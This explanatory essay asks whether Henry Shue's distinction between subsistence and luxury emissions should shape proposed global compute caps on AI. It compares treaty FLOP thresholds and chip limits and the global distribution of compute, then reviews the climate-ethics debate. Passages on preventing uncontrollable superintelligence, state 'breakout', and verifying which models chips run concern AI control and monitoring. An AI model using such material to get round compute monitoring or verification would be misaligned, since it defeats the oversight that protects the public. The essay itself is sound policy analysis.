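# Subsistence and Luxury Uses of Compute under a Global Cap on AI

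## What compute is and what a global cap on AI would limit

A global cap on AI is an international limit on the computing power used for AI systems. The researchers who propose one want to prevent, or at least delay, AI that people could no longer control. They focus on computing power because it depends on physical chips that inspectors can find and count. But the same chips run the AI that a hospital or a school might use. In 1993, the philosopher Henry Shue argued that limits on greenhouse gases should spare the emissions poor people need to live and should fall first on luxuries. A cap on AI raises a similar question about whether to protect a minimum of computing power for health, education and public services in poorer countries while restricting the training of the most advanced models.

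Suppose states have agreed on a cap, and the health ministry of a poor country then asks to buy AI chips. It wants to run a clinical assistant, a language model that nurses in rural clinics could consult about symptoms and doses. The ministry would adapt an existing model to the local language and national treatment guidelines and keep it running, rather than build a new one. Whether the cap would restrict this depends on what counts toward it, which differs between proposals.

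### Compute and its units

Compute means the computing power used to train and run AI models, and also the specialised chips that supply it. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Total FLOP is the amount of computation a job takes, while FLOP per second is the speed of the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the total FLOP of a training run as a rough guide to what the finished model can do, and the speed of a cluster of chips as a guide to whether it could carry out a large run.

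A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. Pre-training uses enormous datasets to give the model its general abilities. Post-training then adjusts the model for a purpose, such as improving its use of a language it handles badly. Frontier training refers to runs at or near the largest scale of the day, meant to produce more capable general models. Inference is running a trained model to get answers, without changing its parameters. The ministry therefore needs inference and perhaps some post-training.

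The gap between training and inference is very wide. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, and yet a single cluster of a few chips can run it. That holds for one copy of the model. Inference for a large public adds up: OpenAI, with around one billion users, split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development.)

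Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the unit as 989 trillion FLOP per second for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, but inference also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, so a count of H100-equivalents can mislead a ministry that only wants to run a model. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a separate index that takes memory and data exchange into account. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while plain compute grew 2.6-fold.

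### Three kinds of cap

Most proposals begin by capping the number of FLOP a training run may use. Developers can estimate this number before a run starts, but they learn what a model can do only once they have trained it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, argues in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that by then it might be too late. FLOP is still only a rough guide to capability, since better data and better algorithms can make a smaller run yield a stronger model. Aguirre (2025) concedes in *Keep the Future Human* that a compute limit is a blunt tool, a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A cap of this kind would hardly affect the ministry's plan to run an existing model. It would affect the adaptation, if the adaptation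 is large, and whether better models come along later.

A limit on the stock of chips, or on total compute, works differently, because the ministry must compete with every other buyer for a fixed supply, however harmless its purpose. Al Ramiah and colleagues include production quotas among their instruments, so the rules would set how much compute comes onto the market and who may buy it. Aguirre proposes a milder limit, on how fast the hardware may run any one model. Scher and colleagues would not reduce the existing stock of chips, but they would require larger clusters to move to monitored sites and chip factories that cannot be monitored to stop production.

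Controls on which models may be run would affect the ministry most directly. Barnett explains that a regime can permit inference freely and police only training as long as no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, deleting it isn't enough, because no state can prove to its rivals that every copy is gone; the parameters of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte. Inspectors would then have to detect forbidden uses on the chips or verify that the chips run only approved models, even in small clusters. If states did not trust the monitoring, the last resort would be to switch the chips off. Whether the ministry could freely run an assistant therefore depends on whether any existing model is judged catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues made that judgement in 2025 and Barnett in 2026, and negotiators would have to make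 it again for the models that exist when they meet.

### Thresholds in the main proposals

The phrase "global compute cap" was in use by 2023. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) recommended a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, around the size of ChatGPT by their estimate. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty to impose such a cap.

The most detailed of these drafts, by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, keeps the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP and bans training runs above it. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval, must be monitored, and may use only methods from an approved list. Post-training has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, and any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be at monitored sites, so an unmonitored building could hold two ordinary eight-chip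 H100 servers but not three.

Models from before the agreement stay legal, even if their training used far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The ministry could therefore run gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with freely available parameters that was trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also allows exemptions in fields such as medical technology, and it denies AI chips above the permitted scale to states that don't join.

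MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. This assumes that the chips run at their full rated speed throughout, which they don't in practice. At half speed, the run would take four years. At that speed, a ministry with 16 chips could train for about two weeks before it reached the monitoring threshold, and for nearly five months before it reached the ceiling on post-training. The draft would therefore leave small adaptations unsupervised. An ambitious one would need sign-off, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft specifies that both American and Chinese inspectors must give it on site.

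Aguirre sets the ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, with a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model (about 100,000 H100s) and mandatory reporting from 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The rule for counting compute matters as much as the limit. Aguirre adds the compute of the original model to that of any fine-tuning, whereas Scher and colleagues count only the compute used to adapt an older model.

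Miotti, who had backed 10²⁴ in 2023, also moved up to 10²⁷. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists that ceiling for *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and colleagues published in 2025. It is less clear whether the 10²⁵ figure in Al Ramiah and colleagues is meant as a prohibition. Their paper mentions it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, but *How to Catch a GPU* lists it as a strict prohibition. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so that may well be the intended reading.

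| Proposal | Ceiling on training | Limit on hardware or speed | Oversight starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taking control* | 10²⁴ FLOP | none stated | a lower threshold, no figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, status unclear | 10²⁰ FLOP per second, as an example | not separate from the ceiling |
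| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| *A Narrow Path*, as Koopmanschap and Barten report it | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |

A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would roll training back, while one of 10²⁷ would stop it slightly above where it is. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (Developers publish little about their compute, so larger runs may exist.) A ceiling of 10²⁷ is twice that, and developers would reach it within months, because the compute of leading runs grows about fivefold a year. A ceiling of 10²⁴ is 500 times lower than Grok 4's run. The ministry could expect new and better general models for a while under the higher ceiling, but under the lower one it would probably have to use the models that existed when the agreement took effect. MIRI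 acknowledges that too low a threshold would forgo a huge amount of value, but it chooses a low one on the ground that nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model requires.

These numbers would all change over time, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year as algorithms improve, by a factor of 3 to 60 in the estimates Barnett collects. A cap meant to hold ability constant has to fall at a similar rate. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research to slow the improvement in algorithms, and would let the head of the treaty's technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency, for thirty days. A cap that starts far above the compute a health ministry uses could eventually fall to that level.

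No global cap exists in December 2026. Governments have used FLOP thresholds to attach duties to large models. The European Union's AI Act contains such thresholds, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to register models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The nearest political proposals come from outside government. In late 2025 tens of thousands of researchers and members of the public signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be safe. MIRI has drafted an agreement for such a ban and sketched a path towards it, starting with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the full agreement is missing. The draft's preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, but none of its fifteen articles, as MIRI summarises them,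 reserves an amount of compute for anyone.

### Where the compute is

Low-income countries have 9 percent of the world's population and roughly 0 percent of its computing capacity, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. High-income countries have 97 percent of the capacity of the 500 leading supercomputers. Low- and middle-income countries other than China have 65 percent of the world's population and 1 percent of that capacity. The capacity of data centres that rent space to customers is spread a little more widely, with 77 percent in high-income countries, 18 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 5 percent in lower-middle-income countries and less than 0.1 percent in low-income countries.

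The World Bank calls these findings "just indicative". It defines compute broadly, as the ability to store, process and transfer data at scale, so its series include much hardware that has little to do with AI. Counts of AI chips show a distribution at least as uneven. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents then, more than 100,000 times the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

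A country without chips can rent them abroad, since compute trades easily across borders, but this has so far done little for the poorest countries. Of the cloud computing services that the United States exported in 2023, 84 percent went to high-income countries, 2 percent to lower-middle-income countries and, after rounding, none to low-income countries, although the trade statistics omit small flows. The World Bank attributes this partly to cost and partly to unreliable electricity, slow internet connections and a shortage of trained staff, none of which a cap would cause or fix. The type of cap still matters a great deal to the ministry because it starts with so little compute. A ceiling on training runs would take away little that it has or was about to get, but a freeze on the stock of chips, with no provision for newcomers, would fix its share at close to zero.

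## Shue's distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions

Poor countries faced a similar prospect in the early 1990s, when governments began to negotiate limits on greenhouse gases. Their people emitted little and would have to emit more to escape poverty, so a limit that fixed every country's share at its current level would have kept them poor. Shue, then at Cornell University, addressed this problem in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993).

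After the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments had to decide whether the next treaty should cover all greenhouse gases at once. Such a treaty would put the methane from a subsistence farmer's cattle on the same scale as the exhaust from a rich commuter's car. Shue coined the term "subsistence emissions" with those cattle in mind, according to a note by the political philosopher Tim Hayward in *Human Rights Versus Emissions Rights* (2007), and the term later came to cover carbon dioxide as well.

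Shue separated four questions of justice about a treaty: who should pay to prevent warming, who should pay to cope with the warming that happens anyway, how wealth would have to be distributed for the bargaining to be fair, and who may emit how much. His distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions belongs to the last question.

### From a limit to a priority

Shue's argument begins with the premise that the world must limit its total emissions. *After You* (Shue, 1994) explains that a limit makes fairness urgent because the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases without warming the surface is scarce, and whatever one person uses is unavailable to others. Like water in a dry region, this capacity is something nobody can make more of. Forests and oceans take up carbon dioxide, but much more slowly than people release it. By contrast, people can create more money by decision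 and more paper by work, and sunlight, though beyond their control, is practically unlimited.

If poor people's emissions must rise and the total may not, rich people's emissions have to fall by at least the same amount. Shue takes his figures from Thomas Drennen, who calculated that the industrialised countries had 15.7 percent of the world's population and emitted 48.5 percent of its carbon. Developing countries other than China had 51.9 percent of the population and emitted 14.9 percent of the carbon. If those developing countries had doubled their emissions while those of China, eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union stayed the same, the industrialised countries would have had to cut theirs by 31 percent to keep the total constant.

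Shue writes that warming is dangerous enough to minimise, at least until minimising it does excessive harm to quality of life and basic rights. A cap that pushed people below a minimum would therefore fail the standard that justified it.

It is most efficient to cut emissions wherever avoiding a ton costs least, since every ton of a given gas warms the planet equally. Shue objected that this ignores what the emissions are for. A regulator might be able to stop a ton of methane by closing a poor farmer's rice field, or an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide by grounding a private jet. Closing the field may well be cheaper, but only because the farmer earns so little. The family that eats the rice would lose far more than the passenger who would have to take a scheduled flight.

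Some emissions are essential to survival or to a decent life, and others are inessential or frivolous. Shue concludes that the essential ones have strong, perhaps absolute, priority. He writes that it is unfair to ask some people "to surrender necessities so that other people can retain luxuries".

Shue asked that emissions be divided "somewhat more equally than they currently are" (quoted in Hickey 2023), which falls well short of demanding equal emissions. His argument also does not need an exact boundary. In *After You*, he remarks that people can argue about where the edge is when a ball lands near the line, but a ball that lands among the spectators is out. He thought the gap in emissions was as clear as the second case, since industrialised countries emitted about ten times as much carbon dioxide per person as developing ones.

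He also thought that, even before any treaty existed, a country that took more than its fair share of a fixed supply did wrong, because it deprived others of something they badly needed. It therefore may not offer to stop as a concession in the bargaining. Shue (2015), in *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably*, later attacked as archaic the idea that sovereignty lets a state ignore the vital interests of people distant in space and time.

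Most climate ethicists accept that people may produce the emissions they need for a minimum standard of living. The first premise is the most vulnerable to changing circumstances, because the conflict between rich and poor over emissions exists only as long as energy comes from fossil fuels. Shue noted in 1994 that solar power would let poor countries grow without adding to total emissions, and he set it aside only because politicians showed no sign of taking it seriously.

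### Permits, prices and cheap clean energy

Shue worried most about cap-and-trade, in which an authority fixes total emissions, issues permits that add up to that total, and lets the holders trade them. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to firms that cannot. Fossil fuel then costs more, because its price includes the price of a permit. A rich household pays more and carries on as before, but a household that could barely afford kerosene goes without. In *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* (2019), Shue recalls that he devised the distinction in 1992 to protect people so poor that they could afford only fossil fuels, because such a market would price them out of energy.

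One protection Shue has discussed is permits that nobody may sell, which would keep a minimum in poor people's hands whatever richer buyers offered. When he presented the later paper in Edinburgh in October 2017, the audience asked whether such permits could serve people whose needs differ, according to PTRG (2017), a political theory group at the university. The worry is fair, because a family in a cold climate needs more fuel than a family in a warm one, and a uniform permit would give both the same amount.

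By then non-carbon energy could be as cheap and accessible as fossil fuel, and Shue changed the distinction to one between subsistence energy and luxury energy. He accepted that the world must soon eliminate all fossil-fuel emissions, including subsistence emissions, but he still had two uses for the distinction.

The distinction can be used to judge what countries do during the transition. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state sets its own target and no mechanism enforces it, so critics need a standard for what each state ought to have offered. Shue favours the Climate Equity Reference Framework, a method that presupposes the distinction when assessing national targets. As McKinnon (2019) describes it in *Climate justice in the endgame for two degrees*, the framework leaves room for the emissions that countries below a development threshold need to develop. It requires rich countries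 to cut their luxury emissions and also pay for renewable energy in those poorer countries.

The other use concerns carbon removal. Many scenarios for limiting warming rely on growing crops for fuel, burning them and burying the carbon dioxide. This takes a great deal of land and water, which poor people need for food. People who have solar power but no land to farm are no longer at risk from a cap on emissions, but they are still at risk from a policy that lets rich countries keep emitting and later use other people's land to remove the carbon. McKinnon extends the concern to proposals for cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, which could disrupt the African and Asian monsoons, according to some models. By 2019, Shue was protecting people's means of subsistence in general, and emissions only where people still depended on them.

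### What makes an emission a subsistence emission

Shue's phrase "survival or decency" leaves much open. The political scientist Duus-Otterstrom (2024), in *Emissions Sufficientarianism*, builds on a stricter account that the same author had worked out a year earlier. On that account an emission is a subsistence emission if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

1. It satisfies a vital interest.
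2. At the time, there is no reasonable way to satisfy that interest with fewer emissions.

Satisfying an interest here means meeting it to an adequate level. Food is a vital interest, but emissions from producing more food than a person needs for an adequate diet are not subsistence emissions. The second condition excludes waste. Even a very poor household's emissions from burning coal would not count as subsistence emissions if it had free and abundant solar power.

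The word "reasonable" matters in the case of someone who lives in a remote area and drives to town. In principle, that person could cycle everywhere and still satisfy every vital interest. Demanding this might be asking too much, and if so, some of the driving counts as subsistence even though it isn't strictly necessary. The definition includes no measure of how much inconvenience is too much, so that is a matter of judgement.

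The philosophers Dominic Roser and Christian Seidel offer a harder case. A very poor person's bus ride in search of work clearly produces subsistence emissions, but it is less clear whether an intercontinental flight to a brother's wedding does. Roser and Seidel think this shows that the boundary between subsistence and luxury emissions is blurred. Duus-Otterstrom replies that the concept is clear enough, and that people hesitate because they are unsure whether attending a brother's wedding is a vital interest.

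Whether the flight is a subsistence emission depends on what counts as a vital interest. On a survival-based view, people have a vital interest in a life of normal length without serious impairment, so the flight does not qualify. On a decency-based view, they have a vital interest in a minimally good life. The flight then qualifies if such a life includes being present at the central events of one's family and no ship or train would get the guest there in reasonable time. The reply locates the disagreement correctly, but it is less help to an official who has to approve or refuse the ticket. The official still needs a theory of vital interests, and people will contest whichever one the official picks. They will also have a motive to stretch it. Duus-Otterstrom cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's warning that everyone gains from defining subsistence ambitiously for themselves and modestly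 for others.

Setting the threshold higher makes the claim to emit larger but weaker. The argument for letting people contribute to a dangerous process is very strong if they would otherwise die early, but weaker if they would otherwise miss a wedding. For this reason, Duus-Otterstrom thinks the right to emit is most plausible when it covers only basic needs.

Meeting the same vital interest can also take more emissions in one place than in another. In a city built around the private car, a worker may have no other way to reach a job, whereas in a city with good trains the same commute by car would fail the second condition. The first city could have built trains decades ago, which bears on who is to blame for the emissions but doesn't change their status, because the worker still needs to get to work today. Status can also differ between the two parties to a transaction. If a shopper buys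 the least carbon-intensive food on sale, its emissions are subsistence emissions for the shopper, but not for the manufacturer if it could easily have made the same food with lower emissions.

"Luxury" is a poor name for all emissions that fail the subsistence test. Driving a large car to collect a child from school when there is a bus does not produce subsistence emissions, but it is clearly less frivolous than taking the same car for a joyride. Duus-Otterstrom therefore contrasts subsistence emissions with non-subsistence emissions and pictures the latter on a ramp of increasing frivolousness. Shue's terms suit the extreme cases he had in mind in 1993, but most energy use in rich countries falls somewhere along the ramp.

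Wealthy people have subsistence emissions too. They also have to eat and keep warm, and under present conditions they cannot do either without emitting something. Most of them could emit far less, but not zero. Defining subsistence emissions as whatever poor people emit assumes that the poor never emit for trivial reasons and the rich never emit for serious ones. Duus-Otterstrom suggests that people are drawn to this definition because they feel that the poor should not have to pay for their emissions. Whether the poor should pay is a separate question from what their emissions are for.

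### Permission without exemption

An emission is permissible if a person does no wrong by producing it. Several climate ethicists have gone beyond permissibility and argued that people bear no responsibility for their subsistence emissions, so nobody may ask them to pay or make amends. Duus-Otterstrom agrees that subsistence emissions are permissible but rejects the claim that people bear no responsibility for them.

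The case against the exemption rests on an example by the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A backpacker caught in a mountain blizzard finds a locked cabin, smashes a window, and stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the owner's furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the backpacker was justified in all of this but owed the owner compensation afterwards.

A permission of this kind is "qualified" because one may do the thing but then has a duty to make up for it. The permission does not depend on fulfilling that duty. The backpacker may break in even knowing that they will never pay, though failing to pay is a separate wrong. If the backpacker is too poor to pay, no duty arises and the permission is "unqualified".

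The same reasoning applies to emissions. People may put their own vital interests first even if this does some harm to others, but this does not excuse them from making amends if they could do so and still have enough. The rich therefore owe amends even for emissions from heating and food, while people who would fall below the minimum if they made amends owe nothing. For example, if everyone with an income above $7,500 a year could afford to make amends, about 20 percent of the world's population would have this duty.

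Making amends can mean offsetting the emissions, paying for others to adapt to climate change, or compensating its victims. None of these works perfectly. Offset schemes have sold credits for protecting forests that nobody was going to cut down, and newly planted trees take years to absorb what a flight releases in hours. If amends could undo the harm completely, any emission would be acceptable as long as the emitter paid, whether it was for subsistence or luxury. Because amends are only partial, it is better not to emit in the first place, and people can reasonably give up a joyride but not an adequate diet.

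One might object that paying the cabin's one owner compensates the person who was harmed, whereas paying into a climate fund will almost never compensate the particular people whom the payer's emissions harmed. Duus-Otterstrom answers that all emissions combine to put people at risk, so emitters owe their duties to everyone at risk. This seems right for a harm that billions of people cause together, though it stretches the ordinary meaning of compensation.

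Other writers defend a narrower exemption, for poor people rather than for a type of emission. *Justifying subsistence emissions, past and present* (2019), a commentary on Shue, argues that any climate policy must at least protect the poor from the costs of cutting emissions. *The limit of climate justice* defends such an exemption even where rich states have failed to supply clean energy and poor people's continued emissions will do harm. But it argues that Shue's version no longer works, because it was not designed for a world in which subsistence emissions themselves threaten the remaining budget. Duus-Otterstrom would shield most of the same people because they cannot make amends without being left with too little.

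### Whether anything beyond subsistence is permissible

A person who gives priority to subsistence emissions may still allow others. Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters most in distribution is that everyone has enough, and Duus-Otterstrom distinguishes two versions of it for emissions. Both hold that everyone has a right to the emissions necessary for a sufficient life. The weak version also permits some other emissions, while the strong version holds that all other avoidable emissions are wrong.

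Most climate ethicists hold the weak version, but they disagree about how to share what remains once everyone has enough. Steve Vanderheiden and Simon Caney both assume that something will remain. Vanderheiden would divide it equally, while Caney would auction it and spend the proceeds on justice.

Lukas Tank denies this, arguing that climate change is already so advanced that any significant quantity of luxury emissions will cause grave harm. Duus-Otterstrom finds this argument too dependent on a disputed estimate, since the world might still limit warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees while producing some inessential emissions. The alternative is a precautionary argument, which requires only uncertainty about whether luxury emissions will cause such harm.

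The argument starts from the premises that subsistence emissions take priority over others and that future people matter as much as present ones. Nobody knows when the world will stop needing fossil fuels, so nobody knows how many subsistence emissions are still to come, and the room for emissions is shrinking. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate change, estimated that the world could emit another 1,150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 degrees of warming. At current rates, that budget would run out in under thirty years. Every inessential tonne emitted today raises the risk that people later in the century will have to choose between going without necessities and causing very dangerous warming. The conclusion is that imposing this risk on them for something inessential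 is wrong, even if clean energy arrives in time and they never face that choice.

Much depends on how pessimistic one should be about the transition. Planning for the most likely path would leave future people exposed to worse ones, while planning for the worst imaginable path would imply that every inessential emission has been wrong since people first suspected that they were warming the planet, which is hard to believe. Duus-Otterstrom assumes that the transition will be difficult, and adds that the degree of pessimism hardly matters because no generation has to give up its own minimum. That limits what the present generation could owe, but leaves open when the risk becomes small enough for inessential emissions to be permissible again, which anyone turning the argument into a policy would need to know.

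Critics also object that a sudden ban on everything inessential would wreck the economy. Duus-Otterstrom replies that if the damage were bad enough to threaten people's minimum, the emissions that prevented it would be subsistence emissions and therefore permissible. This reply is consistent, but it makes the strong version much less strict than it sounds. Emissions from a steelworks or an airline might count as subsistence emissions if enough livelihoods depended on them, which makes it very difficult to tell from the activity alone whether its emissions are subsistence or luxury.

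Another complaint is that it is unfair to hold some people to a bare minimum while others emit as they please. Duus-Otterstrom agrees that this is unfair but denies that it gives anyone the right to add to a serious harm.

The opposite objection is that even the strong version permits too much, since the world's subsistence emissions alone might exceed any safe budget. Duus-Otterstrom imagines a group that must emit to reach its minimum but would push the climate past a tipping point by doing so, greatly harming others. A sufficientarian need not say that the group may emit. The right to a minimum may give way to prevent catastrophe, as most rights do. The people harmed by the warming also have a claim to a minimum, and they may be more numerous, or may stand to lose their lives while the first group would lose only comfort. Even if the group does no wrong by emitting, others may be entitled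 to stop it. These answers all appeal to the same value as the original right. They also show that the right is less absolute than Shue's contrast between necessities and luxuries suggests, because here both sides are defending necessities.

### A right to emit or a right to the means of a decent life

In *Human Rights Versus Emissions Rights*, Hayward objected to the idea of any right to emit. By 2007 some advocates for the world's poor were calling for a human right to a baseline amount of emissions per person. Hayward argued that there are good reasons to recognise a human right to an adequate environment, and that a human right to pollute would contradict it. He also thought that talking about rights to emit draws attention away from the responsibility to reduce emissions. In his view, the worst off have a right to secure access to the means of a decent life. He proposed to secure it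 through fair shares of "ecological space", a measure that covers all kinds of natural resources and environmental services, including the planet's capacity to absorb carbon.

Shue largely accepts the point about rights. According to PTRG's account of the Edinburgh talk, he holds that the inalienable human right is to subsistence and does not include emissions. But he argues that where a society can provide for subsistence only by burning fossil fuel, an institution should give poor people a legal right to the emissions they need. Otherwise, rich countries should transfer enough wealth for them to escape poverty without emitting much. The legal right lapses once people can get affordable clean energy.

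This reply meets the objection to a human right to pollute, and it fits the two-part definition, under which an emission is no longer protected once a reasonable cleaner alternative exists. The practical demand of 1993 still applies to anyone who has no such alternative. A government that takes away a family's kerosene and promises solar power in ten years does not respect the family's right to subsistence, even if its view of pollution is sound.

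Hayward's broader concern still holds. In *Meeting human need under ecological constraints*, Hayward (2019) doubts that falling renewable energy prices are as good a sign as Shue thinks, because a price can leave out the harm a technology does to other people and other parts of nature. Shue himself had cited an estimate that growing fuel crops for carbon removal would take one to two times the land area of India. Hayward points out that communities in India already lose land and livelihoods to projects meant to meet climate agreements. A carbon allowance would be the wrong thing to protect for those communities, because they stand to lose the land they live on.

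## Whether the distinction carries over from emissions to compute

Shue's argument relies on facts about greenhouse gases that may not hold for computing power. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever it was emitted for, the atmosphere has room for only so many tonnes, and some people cannot live decently without emitting. Whether anyone needs AI in the same way is a large question, but we can assume for now that some people do. Whether a cap on AI should give them special protection then depends on whether compute resembles emissions in its harm and scarcity.

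Subsistence compute, by analogy with subsistence emissions, is compute that serves a vital interest when no reasonable alternative would use less compute. A floor is the minimum amount of compute, or of access to AI services, that a cap would have to leave untouched. No published work appears to apply Shue's distinction to compute by name, so this section infers the comparison from the climate literature and proposals for AI caps.

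### Equal tonnes and unequal computations

Every tonne of emissions does equal damage, so a government can spare the poor from cuts without harming the climate further, as long as someone else emits less. Shue could therefore rank emissions by need alone.

Unlike equal amounts of carbon dioxide, equal amounts of compute can carry different risks. A school can run an existing tutoring model a million times without changing its parameters or making it more capable. A frontier training run may use the same kind of chip, but it produces a system whose abilities nobody knows in advance. If a regulator allowed one forbidden run, the risk would go up no matter how much tutoring was switched off in exchange. This gives people who design AI caps good reason to rank computation by danger, as they do.

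The amount of compute used is an imperfect guide to danger. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that some narrow models have dangerous capabilities despite needing little compute. They give specialised military AI as an example of a small-scale use that could pose major risks. Inference can also be dangerous. Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone, and that some models become more capable when they run for longer. The tutoring model is safe because its capabilities are limited, and a much stronger model might not be safe to run at all.

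Chips do resemble tonnes in one respect, though. Scher and colleagues worry about "breakout", in which a state tries to build superintelligence before others can stop it. The state's capacity to do this depends on how many chips it has, whatever their previous use. A chip used in a hospital adds as much to that capacity as an identical chip used to make cartoons. If a cap limits the stock of chips for this reason, regulators can trade chips against each other much as they can trade tonnes. They can leave the hospital its chips and take the same number from the cartoon studio without making breakout any easier. The resemblance is only partial. Frontier development takes thousands of chips, so a ministry with 16 hardly matters, and a chip under constant inspection is less of a threat than one in an unknown building.

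### Need and danger together

A use of compute can be needed or unneeded, and either kind can be safe or dangerous. This gives four combinations:

| Use | Example | Ranked by need | Ranked by danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed and safe | A village school runs an existing tutoring model | Protect | Allow |
| Needed and dangerous | A public laboratory designs a vaccine with a model that could also help design a pathogen | Protect | Restrict |
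| Unneeded and safe | A studio generates entertainment video | Cut first | Allow |
| Unneeded and dangerous | A company trains a frontier model to overtake a competitor | Cut first | Prohibit |

The two rankings agree about the tutoring model and the frontier run but disagree about the video and the vaccine. This may be why applying Shue's distinction to AI seems so natural, since the tutoring model and the frontier run are the cases that come to mind first.

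Entertainment video serves no vital interest, so on Shue's view it should be cut before anything a clinic needs. But a model that only makes films brings nobody closer to superintelligence, so stopping it does not serve the purpose of a cap meant to prevent superintelligence. Grounding a private jet immediately does some good by slightly reducing warming, whereas shutting down a video studio does good only if its chips go to someone who needs them more. The case for restricting harmless luxuries in AI is therefore entirely about distribution, and it no longer applies if there are enough chips for everyone.

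The vaccine case is harder. Suppose the laboratory is in a country with an outbreak of a disease that drug companies have ignored, and that its biology model could also help someone make the pathogen spread more easily. What counts as subsistence compute depends partly on whether an alternative would use less compute. That makes sense for emissions, where using less always means less harm, but for a dangerous model it should also depend on whether an alternative would carry less risk. The laboratory might be able to use a narrower model, or send its questions to a trusted institute that runs the model and returns only the vaccine designs. If either would work in reasonable time, the laboratory has no claim to run the dangerous model itself. This test would probably settle many cases, but not all, since the institute might be slow or might refuse.

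A similar conflict arises when a medical project needs a training run above the ceiling. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body authorise such runs for medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, under its own supervision. The draft lists self-driving vehicles alongside medicine, and the test for both is whether the head of that body deems the activity safe. It does not provide for weighing how badly anyone needs the result. Formally, a project that might save many lives would have no better claim to an exemption than an equally risky one that might shorten commutes.

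### Which caps would make compute scarce

The supply of chips can grow, unlike the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon. Factories make more every year, so a sale to a buyer in Nairobi does not permanently deprive a buyer in Paris. Only some caps on AI would make the supply of chips more like the atmosphere's limited capacity.

A ceiling on training runs limits the size of each run without creating a total that everyone must share. A thousand developers could each train a model just below the limit without reducing what the others may use. Inference would remain unrestricted, and the ceiling might even make it cheaper, judging by *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of how an AI developer divides its chips. In that model, the developer sells less inference than its customers would buy because it values the compute more highly for research. If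 much of that research became illegal, the developer would have reason to sell the compute instead. The amount could be large, since research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The lower price might not last, however, because the model takes the growth of installed compute as given, and companies that could no longer train frontier models might buy fewer chips.

A training ceiling would therefore hardly threaten a floor of inference, though it could still block large adaptations and the arrival of better models.

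A limit on chips threatens the floor much more directly. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no state could build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement. They say the cap should leave room to replace ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". AI chips typically last only a few years, so replacements would take a steady share of production, and that share would go to whoever already owns chips. A country with no chips would get no replacements, so its supply would depend on how much expansion the council considered modest and which applications it approved. This comes close to the climate treaty that Shue feared, in which every country keeps its present share of emissions.

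Under a harsher fallback in the draft's commentary, the parties could ban all production of AI chips if inspectors could not track new chips or stop smuggling. The existing stock would then shrink as chips wore out, and every buyer would have to bid for a share of what remained.

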